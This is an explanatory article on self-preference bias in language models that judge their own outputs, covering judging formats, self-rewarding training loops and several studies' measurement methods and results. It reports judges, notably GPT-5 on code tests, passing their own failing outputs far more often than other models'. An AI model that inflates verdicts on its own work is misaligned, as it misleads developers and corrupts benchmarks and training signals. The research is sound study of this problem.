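# Self-preference bias when one language model both generates and judges outputs

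## What is self-preference bias, and where does one model do both jobs?

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a large language model (LLM), when judging text, to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, relative to how it rates others' outputs. LLMs are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers and developers use them to grade text as well as write it, because human graders are slow and expensive. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score, compare or accept outputs, some of which may be its own. The grades can determine a model's place on a leaderboard or what it learns in its next round of training.

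The definition contains two comparisons: the judge's rating against the quality of the text, and the judge's error on its own text against its error on everyone else's. Write s(y) for the judge's score of an output y, and q(y) for the true quality of y on the same scale. With E standing for an average,

$$\text{bias} = E\left(s(y)-q(y) \mid y \text{ is the judge's own}\right) - E\left(s(y)-q(y) \mid y \text{ is by others}\right)$$

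Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8.2 out of 10 when a fair grade would be 7.5, and gives other models' answers 6.9 when a fair grade would be 6.7. It overrates its own answers by 0.7 and the others by 0.2, so its self-preference bias is 0.5 points. A judge that overrates all answers equally has a bias of zero, and so does one that ranks its own answers first because they are the best. The bias is hard to measure in practice because nobody can directly observe the fair grade, q(y).

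### How a judge gives its verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two judging formats still in use. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. For example, if the question is why the sky is blue, answer A might explain that air scatters short wavelengths more than long ones, while answer B claims that the sky reflects the sea. The judge then returns "A". Under the pairwise prompt in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the judge must weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and finish with the label of the better response.

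In direct scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number, say 4 out of 5 for answer A. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a prompt that adds up points, with one for relevance, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and so on up to five. The fourth point goes to a response "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". This criterion favors chatbot-like prose whoever wrote it, so when a model is compared with a human writer, its effect could be mistaken for self-preference. Direct scoring scales better than pairwise comparison, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, but Zheng and colleagues warned that direct scores may miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

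A yes/no rubric breaks the verdict into separate criteria. For the sky question these might be "names scattering as the cause" (yes), "states that blue light scatters more than red" (yes) and "gives an everyday example" (no). The judge prompt in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) allows "satisfied", "violated" or "not applicable" for each criterion, and demands a word-for-word quotation of any offending step. Training needs a single number, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual weighted sum:

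$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, c_k is the k-th criterion, s is the verdict on that criterion, and w_k is its weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the answer about the sky scores 0.8.

Any of these formats can include a reference solution. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, each in two orders, it judged an incorrect answer to be correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. GPT-4 had written the reference itself beforehand, so this safeguard still depended on the judge's own work.

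### Position bias

Pairwise comparison also introduces position bias, a judge's tendency to favor an answer for its place in the prompt, regardless of who wrote it. To measure this bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed each pair of very similar answers to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the two answers apart.

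Newer judges vary in how much they favor the first answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, which is unlikely to happen by chance (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effects of position on answer options and on information in the prompt. Models with fewer than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) generally had more severe position bias, and long reasoning before the answer nearly removed the effect of where information appeared in the prompt. These findings apply to judging pairs of answers only by analogy, but they are a reason to take extra care with small judges.

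Position bias can look like self-preference. Suppose a judge doesn't favor its own answers but picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time. If an experimenter always puts the judge's own answer first, that answer will win 70% of the time. If the experimenter shows each pair in both orders, the judge's own answer will win 70% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, for an average of 50%, the rate expected without self-preference.

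Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting a win only if the judge picked the same answer in both orders and treating a split verdict as a tie. The drawback is that close pairs, where slight favoritism would matter most, tend to end up as ties. Randomizing the order also works if the sample is large. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) adds a method in which the judge writes its explanation before its score and the experimenter samples several scores for each answer in each position. Some experimenters instruct the judge to disregard the order, as in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, but they can't tell from the instruction alone whether it worked.

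### The first measurements

Self-preference bias first appeared in the literature on LLM judges as "self-enhancement bias", a term Zheng and colleagues borrowed from social psychology. They tested for it on MT-bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, by comparing how often each of six models won under an LLM judge with how often it won under human graders. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than the humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 did not favor itself.

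Zheng and colleagues did not claim to have found self-preference bias. They had little data, and the differences were small. The judges also gave some other models higher win rates than the humans did, and under the definition above, only favoritism beyond that excess counts as self-preference. A controlled experiment would need the same answer in two models' styles, and they saw no easy way to restyle an answer without changing its quality. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts on 85% of pairwise verdicts, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. This high agreement doesn't rule out self-preference, because a judge could still favor its own answers in the cases where it disagrees with people.

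### What counts as the model's own output

In the narrowest sense, a judge grades its own output when the same weights (the parameters that training adjusts) produced both the text and the verdict. The prompts for the two jobs differ.

Training makes it harder to say whether one model does both jobs. The model being trained, called the policy, writes the outputs, and its weights change with every update. Developers often score those outputs with a frozen judge, a model whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains. If the judge started as a copy of the policy, the two are identical at first, but after the first update the judge is grading outputs from a modified version of itself.

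The loosest sense covers a whole model family, meaning models from one developer's line that share data, architecture or training, such as Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 14B. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a widely used benchmark that draws 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 compares each model's answer with a baseline answer from a different version of GPT-4. If GPT-4 favors its own family, models from other families score lower than they should. The benchmark's developers nonetheless found that its results tracked the human votes better than other common automated benchmarks did. Evidence that a judge favors outputs from its own exact weights does not show that it favors its whole family, and switching to another judge in the same family may leave some of the bias.

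### Where one model writes and scores

In benchmarks, a biased verdict distorts a ranking. The harm stops there unless developers use the ranking to choose what to build or release.

In self-refinement, one model drafts an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it, so it both generates and judges within a single task. The methods Self-Refine and Reflexion established this pattern in 2023. In *CriticGen* (2026), the model scores its current answer, diagnoses the weaknesses, writes a suggestion and then revises the answer under the same rubric. This process doesn't require changing the model's weights. A model that overrates its first draft will leave faults in it or accept a revision that makes it worse.

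A model trained on AI feedback learns from the judge's verdicts. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and then trains the policy to score well with that reward model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human annotators with an AI judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the policy then learns to satisfy one model's approximation of human values, along with that model's blind spots and linguistic habits. The judge may be an unrelated model. When it is the policy itself and the training repeats, the result is a same-model loop, in which one model writes the candidates, scores them, and learns from the scores.

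### One round of the loop

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, built such a loop and called it self-rewarding training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. They labeled the resulting model M1.

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and M1 sampled four different answers to each.
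2. M1 scored every answer from 0 to 5 with the additive prompt. Since repeated scores varied, it scored each answer three times and the researchers took the average.
3. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If the four averages were 4.33, 3.67, 3.67 and 2.00, the first and last formed the pair and the middle two dropped out. Where the best and worst scores were equal, the researchers discarded the pair.
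4. They trained M1 on 3,964 such pairs, which produced M2.

M2 then wrote and scored the answers for the next round, which yielded 6,942 pairs for training M3. Yuan and colleagues reported that both the answers and the grading improved over these rounds.

The update in the last step used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. In plain words, DPO makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and measures that change against a fixed reference model, usually the policy as it stood before the update. The standard loss for one pair is

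$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, π_θ the policy's probability for an answer, π_ref the reference model's, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers L by widening the gap between the two terms in the bracket. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the reference model also keeps the policy from drifting too far, and the constant β sets how strongly it does so.

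The judge's scores only determine which answer is y_w and which is y_l in this formula, so a lead of a third of a point counts as much as a lead of three points. Because M1 wrote all four candidates, adding the same amount to each of their scores doesn't change the pairs, but favoring some of the four more than others can. With an accept-or-reject rubric, however, raising every score equally lets more wrong answers through.

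Despite its name, the 2024 loop also relied on people and other models. People wrote the seed examples, a fixed model wrote the prompts, and Claude 2, a rival developer's model, compared versions saved during training to decide when to stop.

### Recent models that act as their own critic

Large developers have since adopted the arrangement. The Chinese company Moonshot AI described a "self-judging mechanism" for K2, an open-weight model it released in 2025. On tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report, K2 produces several responses and ranks them by comparing pairs against rubrics. Moonshot used results from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competition programming, to keep updating K2's judging during training.

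DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, went further in merging the two roles. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped the conventional separate reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy network grades the outputs against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and writing together. By DeepSeek's own assessment, the method gives "highly robust scoring" and needs only a small set of human annotations. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, far more than the small open models in most published experiments on repeated training.

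Moonshot relies partly on checkable tasks as an outside reference, and DeepSeek relies partly on human annotations. But both companies use the policy as the judge on tasks that have no test or answer key, where a judge's mistakes are also hardest to count.

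## How can bias be told apart from a correct preference for better work?

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own answers most of the time when it judges them. Suppose one model solves 90% of a set of mathematics problems, a weaker one solves 50%, and their mistakes are independent. The stronger model will have the only correct answer on 45% of the problems, and the weaker one on 5%. A perfect judge would therefore favor the stronger model nine times as often. If the stronger model is the judge, the same votes will look like favoritism. Researchers can't distinguish bias from a correct preference by counting votes alone, so they need an independent measure of which answers are better.

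### Answers that can be checked

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and the MBPP+ programming tasks, graded by running the code. Eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judged their own answers against those of seven fixed opponents, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The researchers measured accuracy only on questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

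Models that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tests. But they were also more accurate judges (correlations between 0.71 and 0.90), and most of their choices of their own answers were deserved, which Chen, Wei and colleagues call legitimate self-preference. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer on MATH500, that answer was the correct one 97% of the time, compared with only 33% for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU.

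The share of a judge's votes for itself that are correct depends on the opponent as well as the judge. On MMLU, 93% of Qwen2.5 72B's votes for itself were correct when it faced Llama 3.2 1B, but only 45% when it faced GPT-4o. A weak opponent seldom has the only correct answer, so even a judge that always voted for itself would usually be right. A high share is therefore poor evidence that the judge is fair.

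A better test measures how often the judge votes for itself on questions where its own answer is wrong and the opponent's is right. This is the rate of harmful self-preference. Qwen2.5 72B had a rate of 86% on MATH500 and 73.5% on MMLU, compared with 33% and 30% for Llama 3.2 3B. The stronger models made fewer mistakes, but they voted for a larger share of their wrong answers. The pattern was weaker on the programming tasks. In all these trials the judge returned only a label, without reasoning first. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful self-preference was most common in this setting.

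### Outside judges as the yardstick

Essays, advice and translations have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of three "gold" judges instead (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). The paper's DBG score, named for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them.

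In one of their comparisons, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each judged the same 500 pairs of answers, one from each model. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while the gold judges gave it 54.5%, so by the gold judges' standard it underrated its own answers by 2.2 points. Without subtracting the gold judges' rate, Qwen would seem to favor itself slightly, because Llama gave it 50.0%.

The score rests on a simple model of how a judge chooses. Let g be the true quality gap between the judge's own answer and the other one, and b the extra credit that the judge gives its own. Then

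$$\text{DBG} = E\left(\sigma(g+b) - \sigma(g)\right)$$

where σ, the function in the DPO loss, turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the two answers are equally good (g = 0) and b is 0.4, the judge picks its own 60% of the time where a fair judge would pick it 50% of the time, a DBG score of 10 points. With the same b and a large gap of g = 3, the two probabilities are 96.8% and 95.3%, a score of only 1.5. So the same favoritism produces a smaller DBG score in a lopsided match, and scores from different pairings are hard to compare.

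The gold judges also make mistakes. On 100 instructions, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a 66% win rate over Llama 3.1 8B, and human annotators gave it 63%, but the gold judges and the humans agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs. A DBG score of two or three points is no larger than the gap between those two win rates. Google develops both Gemini, one of the gold judges, and Gemma, one of the models under test, so the gold judges aren't fully independent of every judge they check.

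Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models had lower DBG scores, so they recommended them as judges. The 0.5B Qwen2.5 model scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, and the 14B model scored 2.1. Chen, Wei and colleagues found high rates of harmful self-preference in large models, but the two groups measured different things. A DBG score averages over all pairs, including the many that a strong model deserves to win, while the harmful rate covers only the pairs that it deserves to lose.

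### Regression on judge and author

When judges give scores instead of picking winners, a judge that is lenient toward everyone can seem to favor itself if its scores are simply compared with people's. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated leniency from self-preference with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. In slightly simplified notation, their equation is

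$$\text{judge's score} = a_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j \,[\text{own}] + \lambda_F \,[\text{family}] + \eta_d + \text{error}$$

S is the score that human raters gave the answer. The constant a_j measures how lenient judge j is overall, and β_j measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. The term [own] is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ_j is the self-preference bias. λ_F measures any bonus the judge gives other models in its family, and η_d accounts for differences between the qualities being scored, such as helpfulness and conciseness.

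Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.4 to the one written by another model and 0.65 to its own. If β were 1, γ would match the definition of self-preference bias exactly.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts. Three trained people scored each answer on up to six qualities, and the models scored the same answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias. Llama 3 8B underrated its own, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

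The effects were small, around 0.02 in some cases, and most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. But when all the models score so highly, small effects can change a ranking. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about 0.02.

The estimates depend on accurate human scores. If a judge's answers are better but noisy human ratings capture only part of the advantage, the rest is included in γ and looks like bias. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Spiliopoulou and colleagues attribute the low value partly to how many answers received the same high marks. The main results held when they replaced the human scores with those of judges from other model families, and when they controlled for answer length. The regression also assumes that the judge and the raters reward the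 same qualities. If the judge scores a certain style higher than people do, and also writes in that style, γ will include the difference.

### Splitting the bias into two parts

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, wrote the bias in pairwise judging as the judge's average vote for itself minus the share of pairs it deserves to win, and split it into two terms:

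$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP} - \text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{LSP})$$

- Acc is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is the better one.
- LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better.
- ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the probability that it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, which is the rate of harmful self-preference.

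The first product is "unearned credit", the wins that the judge wrongly gives itself, and the second is "unrecognized merit", the wins that it deserves but doesn't give itself.

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 70% of pairs (Acc = 0.7). The judge votes for its own answer in 90% of the pairs where that answer is better (LSP = 0.9) and in 50% of the pairs where it is worse (ILSP = 0.5). Its unearned credit is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and its unrecognized merit is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so its bias is 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08. This equals the difference between the 78% of pairs in which the judge votes for its own answer (0.63 + 0.15) and the 70% in which that answer is better.

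A judge can have a bias near zero and still give unsound verdicts, because the two terms can cancel. If LSP fell to about 0.79, the same judge would have a bias of zero but would still support half of its own worse answers. A strong model can have a low overall bias despite a high rate of harmful self-preference, because few of its answers are worse.

The formula also gives misleading results for a judge that picks winners at random. Such a judge has no preference for its own answers, and its LSP and ILSP are both 0.5. If its answers deserve to win 10% of the time, the formula gives 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, a very large bias. If they deserve to win 70% of the time, the bias is −0.20. Weak judges can therefore appear to favor themselves because they can't tell good answers from bad. The DBG score has the same weakness, since it also subtracts the win rate a judge's answers deserve from the win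 rate the judge gives them. Qwen2.5 0.5B's score of 41.7 points is close to what random choices would produce for a model that seldom deserves to beat Llama 3.1 70B.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Looking only at pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse doesn't remove this problem. The judge got those questions wrong, often because they are hard for it, so it may also be unable to grade other models' answers to them. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control that keeps the same question but replaces the judge's answer with another model's.

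Suppose the question is the capital of Australia. The judge wrote "Sydney" and its opponent wrote "Canberra".

1. The judge compares its own "Sydney" with the opponent's "Canberra", and the experimenters record the probability that it votes for "Sydney".
2. They find a third model that also got the question wrong, and show the judge that model's answer against the same "Canberra".
3. They subtract the second probability from the first, and average the difference over all the questions that the judge got wrong. If several other models also failed a question, they average over those models too.

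If the judge supports its own wrong answers 50% of the time and other models' wrong answers 45% of the time, only 5 of the 50 percentage points are due to the judge having written the answer. The other 45 occur because the judge can't reliably identify the right answer. In the example with a bias of 0.08, authorship would explain 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 of the 0.15 in unearned credit.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those by Chen, Wei and colleagues and by Chen, Wang and colleagues. The reproductions covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, the judge's difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

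The reductions vary widely around the average. The 89.6% matches the plain mean of the reductions in the paper's main table if the four results for news summaries are left out. (The abstract uses the figure for a different quantity, but the table is consistent with the account in the body.) Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge supported other models' wrong answers more often than its own. The 10.4% therefore averages judges with a clear preference for their own answers and judges with none. In 28 of the table's 54 combinations of judge and dataset, the judge still had a statistically significant preference for its own wrong answers.

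The Qwen2.5 judges show how much the control can change the picture. These are their results on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, with Llama 3.1 70B as the opponent:

| Judge | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
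| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model votes for its own worse answers most often, but it votes for other models' worse answers about as often. The 32B model rejects most worse answers, but it votes for its own about twice as often as for other models'. The 0.5B model looks far more biased than the 14B model by DBG score, but controlling for how often each model votes for others' worse answers reverses their order.

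Larger models also showed a clear effect on MMLU after the control. Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 42.1%, a difference of 23.3 points. The differences for Qwen2.5 14B, 32B and 72B were 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 points. So the finding that stronger models favor themselves more when they are wrong still holds, though the effect is much smaller than the raw rates suggest.

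On news summaries, the measured self-preference was negative. GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries a little under half the time, but for other models' worse summaries 67% of the time on one dataset and 70% on the other. GPT-3.5 had similar differences, of −22.2 and −19.8 points. It may be that neither model favors its own summaries, or that the other models' summaries were better. Those compared with GPT-4's came from newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may still have been better than GPT-4's.

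Roytburg and colleagues also measured the judges' uncertainty by the entropy of their votes, which is highest when a judge is split evenly between two answers. Judges were about as uncertain over their own wrong answers as over other models' wrong answers (a correlation of 0.85), which fits the idea that hard questions cause much of the measured bias. But entropy doesn't show which answer a judge favors. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer with 70% probability and for another model's wrong answer with 30% probability, the entropy is the same in both cases, even though the judge favors its own answer by 40 percentage points.

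### Doubts about the control

On subjective tasks, other models decide which answer is worse. The AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness results use the same gold judges as the DBG score, and GPT-5 labeled the news summaries. If a label is wrong and the judge's own answer was better, the judge's correct vote for that answer counts as harmful self-preference. The gold judges agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.60 to 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Roytburg and colleagues call for human labels in future work.

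Strong models also make few mistakes to study. Llama 3.2 3B gave 144 wrong answers on MATH500 and 210 on MMLU, while Qwen2.5 72B gave only 20 and 50. The 20-point difference for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH500 is therefore based on just 20 answers. With so few cases, a real preference can fail to reach statistical significance. Qwen2.5 7B had a difference of 9.4 points on MATH500, based on 29 answers, and narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051).

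The most serious doubt about this control is that the swapped answers may not be equally bad. It guarantees only that both lost to the same opponent's answer. In the Australian example, the third model might have written "Melbourne". If the judge believes Sydney is the capital, it would prefer its own "Sydney" to "Canberra" but reject "Melbourne", even if it ignored who wrote each answer.

To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the mathematics, knowledge and programming tests using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The average difference fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B, barely changed for Qwen2.5 32B (11.6 to 11.8), and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. Agreement with the judge's conclusion therefore can't explain the whole effect in these models.

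Roytburg and colleagues also tried using only the two substitute models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The remaining preference was again 7.9 points for Qwen2.5 72B, but it dropped to 3.9 for Qwen2.5 32B, with a standard error of 3.9, which is compatible with no preference. They consider their findings robust to the choice of substitutes, which is true of the broad pattern of a large reduction, but the size of the remaining preference in a particular model is much less certain.

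Other researchers have tried to match the quality of the compared answers more closely. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers that benchmark judges rate as equally good, and measures how the judge treats its own answers against a baseline that excludes them. The quality scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation. However, the method still relies on models to decide which answers are equally good.

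Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead of generated prose, because style and quality are hard to separate in prose. When the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring, self-preference disappeared. They still scored their own selections slightly lower than others' after controls for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judge. This suggests that the preference left over in the swap experiments may depend on something in the written text, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

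## How large is the bias in recent models, and where is it absent?

The size of the bias depends heavily on the judge and the task. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models answer the same prompts, then judge all the answers, including their own, against yes/no rubrics. The models, all from 2025, belong to five families: Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen3, Claude 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 with its open-weight relative gpt-oss-120B. One judge accepted its own failures 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. Others judged their own answers as strictly as other models' answers, or more strictly.

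### A ratio of two error rates

Pombal and colleagues started from the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts. They counted it criterion by criterion: of all the criteria that a model's answers fail, how many does the judge mark as satisfied? Their measure compares two such rates:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{false-positive rate on the judge's own outputs}}{\text{average false-positive rate on unrelated models' outputs}}$$

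Suppose a judge's own answers fail 50 criteria and the judge marks 15 of them as passed, a rate of 30%. Two unrelated models fail 100 criteria each, and the judge passes 10 of the first model's failures and 20 of the second's, for an average of 15%. The ratio of the judge's rate for itself to this average is 2. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient toward its own answers and those of unrelated models, and a ratio below 1 means it is harder on its own. The average excludes models from the judge's own family because leniency toward them would raise it and make the self-preference look smaller.

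### Results on three tasks

The largest ratios came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Pombal and colleagues used 177 problems with 5,685 hidden tests and turned each test into a criterion. The judge had to decide whether a program passed the test, and running the program gave the true answer. Eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1. These are the results for eight judges, chosen to show the range:

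| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 13.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 15.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 19.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.4 |
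| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −1.3 |

For Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, the 95% confidence interval includes 1, so neither shows a clear preference in either direction. However, only 65% of Qwen3 235B's verdicts on the code tests were correct. It seldom accepted failing code, so most of its mistakes must have been rejections of working code.

IFEval, the second task, has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen3 235B (1.30) differed significantly from 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53. It failed to follow only 32 instructions and, as a judge, wrongly marked 7 of them as followed. If it had caught two more of these failures, its ratio would have been 1.05.

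The third task, HealthBench, consists of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 human-written criteria, many of them subjective. There was no program to check these criteria, so Pombal and colleagues treated the majority vote of five large judges, one from each family, as correct. GPT-5 again had the highest ratio, 1.54, and Gemma 3 4B had 1.16. The two Llama 4 models passed their own failures less often than those of unrelated models. Maverick passed 17.0% of its own and 24.1% of the others', a ratio of 0.71, and Scout had a ratio of 0.80.

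The reference vote on HealthBench includes a member of every judge's family, which may hide some of the bias. When Pombal and colleagues removed the judge's own family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26, while the Llama ratios barely changed.

### What a ratio of 20 means

GPT-5's ratio on code is so high mainly because it rarely passes other models' failures. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each passed 38.0% of their own failures, but Haiku passed 22.3% of unrelated models' failures and GPT-5 passed 1.9%. Haiku's ratio is therefore 1.7, and GPT-5's is 20. With such a small denominator, small changes in it greatly affect the ratio. If GPT-5 had passed 3.8% of the other models' failures, its ratio would have halved, even if it had judged its own code the same way.

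The models rank differently by gap in percentage points than by ratio. Llama 4 Maverick has a modest ratio of 1.34, but its gap of 19.9 points is the second largest in the table. GPT-5 has the largest ratio and the largest gap.

A lenient judge can't reach a high ratio. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B passed 95.8% of unrelated models' failed outputs, so its ratio would have been only 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own failed outputs. Its actual ratio of 1.03 is close to that maximum and reflects leniency more than fairness.

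The effect on a benchmark score also depends on how often a model fails. GPT-5's programs failed 337 of the 5,685 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of these failures, adding about 2.3 percentage points to its pass rate. The same kind of mistake added an average of 0.4 points to the pass rates of the ten unrelated models. So a ratio of 20 gave GPT-5 an advantage of roughly 1.8 points on this benchmark, before counting any working code that it wrongly rejected. That could still decide a close ranking, and the errors could matter more if the same judge selected training data from difficult problems, where failures are common.

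### Are a strong model's failures harder to spot?

GPT-5's programs passed 94% of the tests, so the mistakes in the few that failed may be harder to spot than a weak model's. Roytburg and colleagues designed their swapped-answer control to address the same problem in pairwise judging.

Pombal and colleagues measured how hard each answer was to judge by the average accuracy of all twelve judges on it. Across the twelve models, those that passed more tests had failures that were harder to judge (a correlation of −0.71 between pass rate and the judges' accuracy). About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were on answers that the judges assessed with less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

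They then recalculated the ratios within groups of answers of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 where the judges were 50–60% accurate, 14.7 at 60–70% and 7.4 at 70–80%. For gpt-oss-120B, the ratio fell to 1.1 at 50–60%, which is compatible with no preference, but was 4.0 at 70–80%. Difficulty may therefore explain much of the result for gpt-oss-120B, though the intervals are wide.

A second check used only tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed, so that the test was equally hard for both. GPT-5 judged its own failed outputs as passing 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7.1 times as often as gpt-oss-120B's, and 12.3 times as often as Qwen3 235B's. These ratios are smaller than the original 20 but still large. Each comparison used only 209 to 247 tests, and the interval for the Qwen3 235B ratio runs from 6.5 to 39.

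However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, such as mishandling a rare input or solving the wrong problem. GPT-5 might also repeat its own misreading of a problem when it judges, and these code tests have no equivalent of the matching wrong answers that Roytburg and colleagues used.

The intervals on the code results are probably too narrow as well. Pombal and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual tests as if they were independent. But each problem has about 32 tests, so one faulty program can account for many of GPT-5's 337 failures, and a single misjudgment of that program can produce many false passes. The direction of GPT-5's result is hard to doubt, but a different set of problems could give a very different ratio.

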